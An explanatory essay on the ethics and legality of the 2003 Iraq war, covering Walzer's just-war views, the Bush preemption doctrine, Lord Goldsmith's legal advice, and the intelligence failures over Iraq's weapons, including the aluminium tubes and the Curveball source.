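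Walzer did not oppose all force against Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the peace terms restricted Iraq's weapons, and Walzer compared the country to a prisoner on parole. He thought a war to enforce the inspections would have been just in the 1990s, when Iraq was obstructing them. He also predicted that if inspections failed again and allies still refused to act, many people like him would "very reluctantly" support the American war. This concession is surprising, because failed inspections would not by themselves show that Iraq intended to attack. It makes more sense as an argument for enforcing the peace terms than as an application of his sufficient threat standard.

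By February 2003 the inspectors were back. Writing in The New York Review of Books, Walzer admitted that the American threat of war, which he had opposed, was the main reason for their return. He didn't want to rely on deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq. He doubted that deterrence would work on such a regime, and he expected Israel to answer an Iraqi bomb by sending out ships with nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert. Instead he proposed to keep and improve three existing measures:

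- *Inspections* would continue indefinitely, with troops nearby so that Iraq could not obstruct them again.
- *No-fly zones* would keep Iraqi aircraft out of about half the country and protect the Kurds and Shia from their own government. American aircraft enforcing them were bombing radar and anti-aircraft sites about twice a week.
- *Sanctions* would still keep out weapons and military technology but let in more civilian goods. Even so, Walzer expected them to cause severe hardship.

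Walzer knew that a short war followed by the end of all three might sound more humane, but nobody could guarantee that it would be short. After the invasion began, *So, is this a just war?* (Walzer, 2003) called America's war unjust because measures short of full-scale war could almost certainly have disarmed Iraq. It also called Saddam Hussein's war unjust because he was defending his regime and not his country. Walzer hoped for a quick American victory.

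In a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer generalized his position. He still held that preventive war was unjustified, but said that "preventive force" short of war could be used to contain a brutal regime with a record of aggression or massacre. The usual objections did not apply to such force, he argued, because it lacked war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. Weighing the consequences could favour war only on optimistic assumptions about the harm it would do, and he thought it wrong to be that optimistic when other people would bear the risks.

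That is a good reason to prefer containment to invasion, but it doesn't fully answer his own objection about harming people who threaten no one. Iraq's past aggression could justify restrictions on its government, but the malnourished children he mentioned had no part in that aggression. Walzer put much of the blame on Saddam, who could have spent Iraq's money differently. Still, his case for sanctions depends partly on their doing less harm than war, and in 1977 he had doubted that anyone could decide when to fight by such comparisons.

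## What did the Bush doctrine claim, and how was the Iraq war justified?

The Bush doctrine held that the United States may use force against dangerous states and terrorist groups before their threats are fully formed. Walzer wanted current signs that an enemy meant to attack, but President George W. Bush and his advisers argued that the most dangerous enemies might give none. They used this argument to win public support for war with Iraq. The formal legal case for the invasion was instead based on Iraq's breach of the ceasefire that followed the 1991 Gulf War.

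### From West Point to the National Security Strategy

Bush set out the doctrine on 1 June 2002 in a speech to graduating cadets at the US Military Academy (Bush 2002, *Graduation Speech at West Point*). He said the attacks of 11 September 2001 had cost less to carry out than a single tank, and that with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons even "weak states and small groups" could do catastrophic harm. He granted that deterrence and containment still worked in some cases. But he thought threats of retaliation meant nothing to terrorists with no country to defend, and that nobody could contain "unbalanced dictators" who might secretly give weapons to terrorists. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long," he said. He didn't name Iraq, though the Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech* took Iraq to be his main concern.

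In September the administration put the argument into chapter V of its National Security Strategy, which the Acronym Institute's *A Distinctly American Internationalism* (2002) reprints. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deterrence will not reliably work on terrorists or on the rulers of "rogue states".
2. These enemies can hide their weapons and use them without warning.
3. The greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing.
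4. The United States must therefore "adapt the concept of imminent threat", which had usually meant a visible mobilization of forces.

The administration added that it would not use force against every emerging threat, and that other nations should not use preemption "as a pretext for aggression".

### Could the United States deter Iraq?

Few critics disputed the claim that deterrence fails against terrorists. Record (2003), in *The Bush Doctrine and War with Iraq*, called al-Qaeda "inherently undeterrable", although he thought an attack on Iraq would be a mistake. Critics disputed whether deterrence also fails against dictators, who have palaces, armies and their own lives to lose.

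Supporters of the war could argue that Saddam Hussein was hard to deter without claiming that he was mad. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who supported an invasion, called him "often unintentionally suicidal" and worried that he would take terrible risks without knowing it. Saddam had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, both times with disastrous results, and he surrounded himself with people who told him what he wanted to hear. A threat of retaliation deters a ruler only if he understands it.

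Record replied that Saddam had used chemical weapons only against Iranian troops and his own citizens, who could not retaliate. In 1991 he did not use them against the United States or Israel, but he ordered missile crews to fire chemical and biological warheads at Tel Aviv if enemy forces advanced on Baghdad, which suggests that he was saving the weapons to protect his regime. His invasion of Kuwait is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks, because Washington had not clearly warned him against it. Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) observed in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that Washington made its commitments clear after the Gulf War, and that Saddam did not attack an American ally in the region again.

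The administration had also shown some faith in deterrence. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction rogue states acquired would be "unusable", because using them would bring "national obliteration". In 2002 the administration reportedly threatened Iraq with annihilation if it used such weapons. That threat made sense even if officials were unsure it would work, but not if they thought Saddam could not be deterred at all.

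This evidence makes an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States look unlikely, but it is less reassuring about what Saddam might have done to his neighbours with a nuclear weapon. Steinberg and his colleagues opposed the new doctrine, but they thought a nuclear-armed Saddam might attack the Kurds or seize Kuwaiti oil fields, believing the United States would not dare to overthrow him. That was a good reason to keep him from getting a bomb. Whether it was a reason for war in 2003 depended on how close he was to having one and whether containment could stop him.

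Vice President Dick Cheney argued that containment had failed. In *Remarks by the Vice President to the Heritage Foundation* (The White House, 2003), he listed twelve years of diplomacy, more than a dozen UN resolutions, hundreds of inspectors, thousands of flights over the no-fly zones and several rounds of airstrikes, none of which had made Iraq comply with the ceasefire. But containment was mainly meant to keep Iraq from attacking its neighbours or building a nuclear bomb, which did not require full compliance. After the invasion, search teams found no active nuclear programme, which is strong evidence that containment had achieved this purpose.

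### Hidden weapons

Satellites can detect an army assembling over weeks, but a terrorist can carry a biological weapon in a bag. In his State of the Union address of January 2003, Bush asked Americans to imagine the hijackers of 2001 armed by Saddam, and said "one vial, one canister, one crate" would be enough for an attack (White House, 2003). Steinberg and his colleagues accepted this reasoning for known terrorist groups, whose past attacks and declared aims make up for the lack of warning about the next attack.

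The case for invading Iraq under the doctrine depended on Saddam giving weapons to terrorists. Record doubted that he would. Saddam had possessed chemical and biological weapons for years, and there was no evidence that he had shared them. He was a secular dictator who had killed Muslim clerics, and he would have had to trust a religious movement he couldn't control. Washington might well blame him for an al-Qaeda attack with such weapons even if he left no trace. The CIA thought he might help terrorists carry out such an attack on the United States if he became convinced he couldn't prevent an American invasion. If the CIA was right, invading Iraq was one of the surest ways to bring about the attack Bush feared.

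Record also thought Iraq was the wrong place to start. Terrorists could more easily look for weapons in the poorly guarded stockpiles of the former Soviet Union, yet the administration had tried to cut the money for destroying those stockpiles.

A state can't bomb a laboratory it can't find, so overthrowing the whole government becomes more tempting the better an enemy hides its weapons. Steinberg and his colleagues warned that announcing a policy of preemption would encourage enemies to hide more. Outsiders also can't easily tell a well-hidden weapon from no weapon at all, which mattered a great deal in Iraq.

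### The risk of waiting

The claim that graver threats make inaction riskier is plausible if risk means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one in a hundred chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people has the same expected death toll as a certain attack that would kill 1,000. The attack's distance in time affects the calculation only because distant attacks are usually less certain.

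In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan gives an example in which an attack is highly probable but not imminent. You have an illness that will temporarily paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless, and you find the plan worked out in his diary. The police don't believe you, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now.

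In the example, you have read your enemy's plan, but the administration never published evidence of an Iraqi plan to attack the United States. In chapter V it allowed for uncertainty about "the time and place of the enemy's attack", but not about whether the enemy would attack at all. McMahan points out that a state must discount the size of a threat by its probability before claiming that a war is proportionate.

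A fair calculation would also include the risks of war. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Bush's father, warned in August 2002 that invading Iraq would seriously damage the campaign against terrorism, because other countries would cooperate less. Record feared that an invasion would help al-Qaeda recruit, and that a doomed Saddam would strike Israel. He added that the administration had said very little about who would govern Iraq afterwards.

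Condoleezza Rice gave two versions of the argument within a month. In September 2002 she said that "we don't want the smoking gun to become a mushroom cloud", which mentions only the danger of waiting. In October she said that "the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action", which is much better because it requires a comparison. The September version is closer to the "one percent doctrine" that the journalist Ron Suskind later attributed to Cheney.

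### Did the administration adapt imminence or abandon it?

If imminence is required only because it is strong evidence of coming harm, other strong evidence could suffice, like the diary in McMahan's example. A government could then drop the imminence requirement and instead require strong proof that an attack is coming, much as Travalio proposed.

The administration did not propose such a replacement. Record complained that the doctrine gave no criteria for judging when a threat justified a first strike. The Soviet Union before 1949 and China before 1964 fitted its description of a rogue state seeking nuclear weapons, so it could have supported attacking either. It also gave no reason for attacking Iraq but not North Korea, whose nuclear programme was more advanced.

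McMahan agrees with the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan that the administration had repudiated the imminence requirement while claiming to revise it. He also objects to the administration's statement that legal scholars had "often" required an imminent threat, since this implies that some had accepted less. Gray does accept less than an imminent threat, but few lawyers would have gone as far as the administration.

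### Reviving the authorization of 1990

Steinberg and his colleagues argued that the United States did not need a new doctrine to deal with Iraq, because the Security Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm. The official legal case relied on three of the Council's resolutions:

- *Resolution 678* (1990) authorized a coalition to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area.
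- *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction.
- *Resolution 1441* (November 2002) found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The Council adopted it unanimously.

Under the revival theory, the Security Council only suspended its 1990 authorization to use force when it declared the ceasefire, and a serious enough breach of the ceasefire terms would bring that authorization back into effect. Britain and the United States had relied on this theory when they bombed Iraq in December 1998, and the UN's chief lawyer had supported a version of it in 1992.

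Britain thought that the Security Council had to decide whether Iraq was in breach, just as a court decides whether an offender has broken the terms of a suspended sentence. The United States thought that any member state could judge for itself, because a breach was a matter of objective fact. If Britain was right, the invasion was lawful only if what the Council had already decided in Resolution 1441 was sufficient.

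The text was ambiguous about whether going to war required a further Council decision. If Iraq lied about its weapons or failed to cooperate fully, this would be a further material breach, which inspectors would report to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet "to consider the situation". American officials emphasized that "consider" does not mean "decide", and that France and Russia had tried and failed to include a requirement for a further decision. Opponents of the American reading emphasized "for assessment", arguing that there would be little point in asking the Council to assess a breach if states could go to war whatever it concluded.

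### Goldsmith's advice

Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, gave Prime Minister Tony Blair secret advice on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion. The Guardian published it two years later as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005). Goldsmith ruled out self-defence as a legal basis for the war. He accepted that what counts as imminent might depend on the circumstances, especially where terrorists or nuclear weapons were involved, but wrote that "there must be some degree of imminence". He did not believe that international law recognized a broader right to preempt future dangers. He also saw no basis for a humanitarian war, which left UN Security Council resolutions as the only possible legal justification.

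Goldsmith accepted the revival theory but doubted whether Resolution 1441 was enough to trigger it. His conclusions appear in *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war. He advised that the "safest legal course" was to obtain a second resolution. He thought "a reasonable case" could be made without one, but warned that a court might well disagree. That case would also need "strong factual grounds" for concluding that Iraq had missed its final opportunity.

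He had come to this view partly because American officials assured him that France had knowingly accepted a text requiring only a discussion. In a transcript, *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March*, he admits that Britain had little hard evidence of this beyond "a couple of telegrams".

The Inquiry describes how the advice of Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, became firmer. In November 2002 he had been pessimistic about the legal basis for war without a second resolution. On 11 March the head of the armed forces and a senior government lawyer asked him for a clear answer, and on 13 March he decided that the "better view" was that war would be lawful. The Council had adopted nothing new since his written advice of 7 March. His office then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Blair's office did so in a short letter. Blair therefore made this judgement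 himself, although Britain had always held that it belonged to the Council. The cabinet never received the 7 March advice, which set out the arguments on both sides.

### Why most states and lawyers rejected the argument

Britain, the United States and Spain sought a second resolution. Under their final draft, Iraq would have missed its last chance unless the Council found by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. France said it would veto the draft, and the sponsors withdrew it when they could not find enough votes. It was hard to claim that the Council had authorized a war after most of its members had declined to support one, although a state may ask for authority it already has, to be safe.

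Goldsmith acknowledged that few academic lawyers accepted the revival theory. The Council had authorized force in 1990 to free Kuwait, which coalition forces did within months. Since the Council had also set the terms of the ceasefire, critics thought that only the Council could decide that the ceasefire was over. They also objected that an invasion was out of proportion to Iraq's failure to meet its disarmament obligations. Goldsmith had foreseen part of this objection. The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq* quotes his warning that "regime change cannot be an objective of military action", but the coalition set out to remove Saddam's government. *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*, by Bindman, recounts that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned over the decision to go to war.

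A minority of lawyers still defend the theory. The British legal blog Head of Legal calls it reasonable but agrees with Goldsmith that a second resolution would have been safer. The theory is easier to defend for limited strikes like those of 1998 than for an invasion.

### Cheney on imminence

By October 2003, American search teams had spent months in Iraq without finding any stockpiles. In his Heritage Foundation speech that month, Cheney addressed the complaint that the threat from Saddam had not been imminent. He answered with a question he credited to Bush: since when had "terrorists and tyrants announced their intentions, politely putting us on notice"?

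McMahan reads this as a concession that Iraq had posed no imminent threat, but strictly, Cheney conceded only that the war's justification did not depend on one. The administration had openly rejected the imminence requirement two months before the invasion, when Bush asked the same question in January, so Cheney was not retreating in response to the failed search for weapons.

Many people could have missed this. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Calls Iraq Imminent Threat* reported that Bush's January speech promised evidence of an imminent danger, and CBS News wrote in October that the administration had claimed one. Officials made the danger sound close even when they avoided the word "imminent", as when Bush said in 2002 that Iraq could be "less than a year" from building a nuclear weapon.

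Cheney's question is also a weak argument. In the same speech he said that Osama bin Laden had declared war on the United States years before the attacks of 2001, so at least one terrorist had announced his intentions, though not the date. Nasser had also publicly announced the closing of the straits in 1967. Cheney's evidence against Saddam was past aggression, hostility to the United States, payments to the families of suicide bombers and alleged ties to al-Qaeda. None of this was a current sign that Saddam meant to attack the United States, and Walzer's first condition would require such a sign.

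The search teams had found undeclared laboratories and plans for banned missiles, and Cheney said that each find confirmed a breach of Resolution 1441. This argument did not depend on Iraq having stockpiles, because Iraq could break the resolution just by hiding equipment or making a false declaration. But an undeclared laboratory is a much smaller danger than a nuclear weapon in the hands of terrorists, and a much weaker reason to invade a country.

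## Why was the intelligence on Iraq's weapons wrong?

American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq mainly because they came to treat a reasonable suspicion almost as a fact. They had little new information after 1998, and they accepted weak evidence when it fitted what they already believed. Iraq made the mistake easier by lying about its weapons for years.

The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) is the fullest American account of the failure. President Bush appointed the body that wrote it, the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction, usually called the Silberman-Robb commission after its chairmen. The commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons.

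### The estimate of October 2002

Before September 2002, US agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. Senators asked for one while Congress was debating war. The agencies had about three weeks for work that normally takes several months, and settled their differences in a single long meeting. The haste probably didn't change the conclusions, because the analysts already believed them.

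After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. The table compares its findings with the agencies' main judgements.

| | The agencies in October 2002 | The Iraq Survey Group after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence). | Iraq ended its programme in 1991, and its ability to rebuild one declined afterwards. |
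| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons (high confidence) and mobile factories for making more. | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its remaining bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992. It had no mobile factories. |
| Chemical | Iraq had chemical weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, and was making more. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 and did not resume production. A few older munitions remained. |
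| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that broke the UN's 150-kilometre limit (high confidence) and a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. | Iraq had missiles that broke the limit, but no Scuds. |

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to resume making chemical weapons once UN sanctions ended. He was therefore a possible future danger, but a much more distant one than the agencies had described.

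The agencies were far less sure of Saddam's intentions than of his weapons. The estimate's declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) expressed low confidence about when he would use the weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda if he became desperate. The agencies thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war. Even if they had been right about every weapon, their estimate would have given little support to the Bush administration's warnings that Saddam might attack the United States or arm terrorists.

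Three groups of specialists dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy rejected the most important piece of nuclear evidence. The US Air Force's intelligence director thought the small drones Iraq was building were more likely intended mainly for reconnaissance than for spreading chemical or biological agents. The Survey Group later agreed with him.

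The public saw a more confident version of the estimate. On 4 October, three days after the agencies completed the classified estimate, the head of the CIA published an unclassified paper with almost the same key judgements but much less detail, as the Senate committee explains in *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public text, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued". Dropping "we judge" presented the agencies' inference as something they knew. The Australian parliament later marked all such omissions in *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

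### What Iraq's past had taught the analysts

The agencies had good reason to be suspicious, because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear and biological weapons programmes before. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a large hidden programme that had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted that before the Gulf War it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents and loaded some into bombs and missile warheads.

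These discoveries made analysts afraid of missing something again. They also had few ways to check. UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the United States had no embassy there, and the CIA had no Iraqi sources of its own who reported on the weapons programmes. One senior policymaker told the commission that the agencies were "running on fumes".

The commission faulted analysts for reversing the burden of proof, though not for suspecting that Iraq still had weapons. CIA nuclear analysts said they could have concluded that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme only if a reliable and very well-placed informant had told them so. They had no such informant, so almost nothing they were likely to learn could have changed their minds.

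### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. Most agencies sided with the CIA, and in the estimate they called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

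That conclusion required the tubes Iraq was trying to buy to be a poor fit for rockets, but they had the same dimensions as the tubes in Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in that rocket. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket tubes' dimensions in August 2001, but the CIA was relying on the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known them.

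The CIA also passed up a chance to discover the mistake. Iraq had copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it already believed the tubes were for centrifuges.

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, but the centrifuges would have been very inefficient. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever operated so many centrifuges. The State Department's analysts thought the tubes were much more likely to be for rockets, given the size of the order and Iraq's unusual carelessness about keeping it secret.

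The CIA and its allies interpreted ambiguous details as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. They argued that the high price Iraq was paying, up to $17.50 a tube, suggested that the purchase was important. The Energy Department asked an American manufacturer for a quote. The manufacturer quoted $19.27 a tube, even without Iraq's demanding specifications.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The CIA told policymakers this was probably a "cover story". The explanation was true, but once analysts had decided it was a lie, Iraq could not clear itself by repeating it.

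The Survey Group found no design for a centrifuge that would use such tubes. It did find that Iraq was accepting less precise, home-made tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy very precise ones abroad, which might have puzzled even an open-minded analyst. According to the Survey Group, engineers had tightened the specifications partly to impress a demanding boss, and they feared being blamed if rockets failed. Foreign analysts had looked for a technical reason for a choice made largely because of office politics.

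The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on weaker evidence, including a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The documents behind that report were forgeries. One gave the date of a meeting as a Wednesday when that date was a Friday. The State Department warned in October 2002 that the documents might be false, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, Bush cited a British claim that Iraq had sought African uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized the forgeries as soon as it reviewed them.

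Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main nuclear judgement, and even it believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Until 2000 the agencies said Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they said it did have them, largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his statements to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He described trucks fitted out as biological weapons factories that could move to avoid inspectors. He also claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers.

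The foreign service would not let American intelligence officers question Curveball. It said he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. In May 2000 an American official met him briefly to check for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent. The tests were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover.

The Defense Intelligence Agency didn't check whether the source code-named Curveball was honest, because it thought that was the analysts' job. CIA analysts believed him because his descriptions were detailed and technically plausible, and because a mobile biological weapons programme made sense for a government that was hiding from inspectors. Those were reasons to investigate his story further, but they didn't show that he had seen what he described, especially if he could have learned some of the details from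 public sources.

By 2001 there was physical evidence against his account. Satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks used at one site. Analysts set the problem aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites.

In the estimate, the agencies cited several sources for the claim about mobile factories, but the other three sources had supplied only one report each. One of them had ties to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam. The Defense Intelligence Agency declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the invasion.

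The CIA received a more serious warning that autumn. A representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. In December an officer from that division argued at a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball, but the agency's biological weapons analyst defended him and prevailed. The analyst had some reason to do so, because the foreign service still officially supported Curveball's reports.

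Those involved disagree about how far the warning went. The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. He also said that he had mentioned problems with the reporting to the director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council. McLaughlin did not remember any such conversation, and Tenet said that Curveball had not come up. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but it found no sign that anyone told Powell, who used Curveball's information in his speech on 5 February 2003.

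After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the mobile programme began, and had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and the agency concluded that he had invented his story, probably to win permanent asylum. Two trailers that the CIA had identified in 2003 as probable weapons factories were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

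The agencies hid how much they depended on this liar, which was less excusable than believing him, since any intelligence service can be fooled. Readers of the estimate could not tell that a claim made with "high confidence" came mostly from a man American intelligence had never been able to question.

### Chemical weapons from missing records

The agencies admitted in the estimate that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, yet they put it at 100 to 500 metric tons. They had started from discrepancies between Iraq's declarations about its old chemical weapons and what UN inspectors could verify. In 1998 inspectors saw an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran in the 1980s than outsiders had thought, which would have left more munitions unaccounted for.

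The agencies used such gaps to estimate in 1999 that Iraq had between 10 and 100 tons, and that it could make another 200 from chemicals also missing from the accounts. In 2002 they raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tons, basing the upper limit partly on how much Iraq had possessed before the Gulf War. No one ever counted actual weapons. A government may be unable to account for a shell because it hid it, but it may also have lost the paperwork or destroyed the shell without keeping a record.

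The claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons came mainly from satellite pictures of trucks. From March 2002, analysts saw tankers at or near suspect depots. Iraq had once used tankers of this type when moving chemical weapons, so the analysts inferred that they were accompanying such weapons again. They took the amount of traffic as evidence that the army already had chemical weapons in its supply system, and inferred from this that Iraq must have made more in the past year.

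If each of these three inferences had an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the one before it was right, the final conclusion would have only about a 51 percent chance of being right. Analysts built each judgement on an earlier one without carrying forward its uncertainty, a problem the commission called "layering". The tankers could also have been carrying water or standing by to put out fires. After the war, the agency that interprets satellite pictures concluded that the activity at one of the most suspicious sites had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

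Even the increase in truck traffic may not have been real. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and began photographing some depots regularly for the first time. The analysts did not fully understand this, so they may have seen more trucks only because they had more pictures.

Information from people was no better. One source reported that Iraq had built a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin, a nerve agent. Analysts knew that castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin, yet they decided that the factory could make both instead of doubting the source. Another source claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts dismissed that claim as absurd but kept others from the same man.

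Curveball also influenced this judgement. One chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Policymakers who thought they had separate evidence for the two programmes were therefore relying on the same false story for both.

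### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, just before the invasion. Hans Blix's teams, which looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

UN inspectors found no evidence of stockpiles or revived weapons programmes, though they could not account for some of Iraq's older chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. Blix's teams found some empty chemical warheads and determined that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began destroying those missiles under supervision. ElBaradei's inspectors concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger documents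 were forged. The American claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme had therefore lost its main evidence before the war began.

Few people in Washington changed their minds, partly because they expected Iraq to hide its weapons well. American agencies thought Iraq had agreed to readmit the inspectors partly because it was confident they would find nothing. The CIA had already told one policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors showed the mobile laboratories were "well hidden".

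An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence that there are no weapons if the searchers would probably have missed them anyway. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 90 percent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons. If inspectors would miss existing weapons half the time, finding nothing should reduce that chance to about 82 percent. If they would miss them nine times out of ten, it should fall only to about 89 percent. Finding nothing should never raise the estimate, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons. Analysts who took empty searches as proof of skilful concealment were making a logical mistake, not just being cautious.

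Hundreds of inspections should have lowered analysts' confidence more than a single one, although one good hiding method could have defeated many of them. Claims about a nuclear programme were also easier to test than claims about chemical weapons, because a nuclear programme needs large equipment, specialized materials and many trained people, while a small stock of chemical shells might stay hidden for years.

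Another reason the inspections persuaded so few people was that American policy required Iraq to prove it had disarmed, so the inspectors' failure to find weapons did not settle the matter. This was a defensible way to decide whether Iraq was obeying the Security Council but a poor way to decide whether it was dangerous, because a government can fail to account for old weapons that no longer exist.

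### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

After the Gulf War, Iraq declared only part of its arsenal to the United Nations. Saddam expected the inspections to be short and the inspectors easy to deceive. When the inspections proved thorough, he had Hussein Kamil secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991. Iraq failed to document much of the destruction. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, thought only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to halt the programmes.

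Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed the weapons without admitting that it had hidden them. After Kamil's defection in 1995, it released large quantities of documents. These made inspectors more suspicious because they showed how much Iraq had lied, and sanctions remained in place.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's "Cheater's Dilemma" (2020), which draws on Iraqi records, examines how a state that has cheated on an agreement chooses how much of its past to reveal. If it reveals little, inspectors will keep looking for the rest, but revealing a great deal gives its opponents fresh evidence of dishonesty and may bring nothing in return. She argues that Saddam's government also struggled to control its officials. Many had learned to conceal things and feared punishment, so they did not always cooperate with inspectors even when their leaders wanted them to.

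The Survey Group put more weight on Iran. It thought that Saddam, who had fought Iran for eight years, did not want Iranian leaders to know how weak he was, and so resisted inspections that might have shown he had no chemical or biological weapons left. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that he was deliberately leaving it unclear whether he had such weapons.

Both accounts have some merit. Iraq publicly insisted for years that it had no banned weapons, which is hard to square with a bluff. But Saddam had boasted enough in private that his generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had none. Many senior commanders still thought in March 2003 that Iraq had chemical weapons in reserve. Foreign analysts could hardly have been certain that Saddam had disarmed when his own generals were not.

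But the analysts could have considered the possibility. The commission found that in twelve years American agencies had produced no paper asking whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. The official responsible for estimates on the Middle East said it would have been very difficult to publish such an idea, even as an exercise in challenging the accepted view.

### Honest mistakes or political pressure?

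Many critics suspected that the Bush administration had pushed the agencies towards the answer it wanted. The Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence of this, and every analyst it questioned denied changing a judgement because of political pressure. The Senate Intelligence Committee had blamed a shared presumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, although three of its Democratic members said officials had pressed analysts by repeatedly sending them back to reconsider their conclusions.

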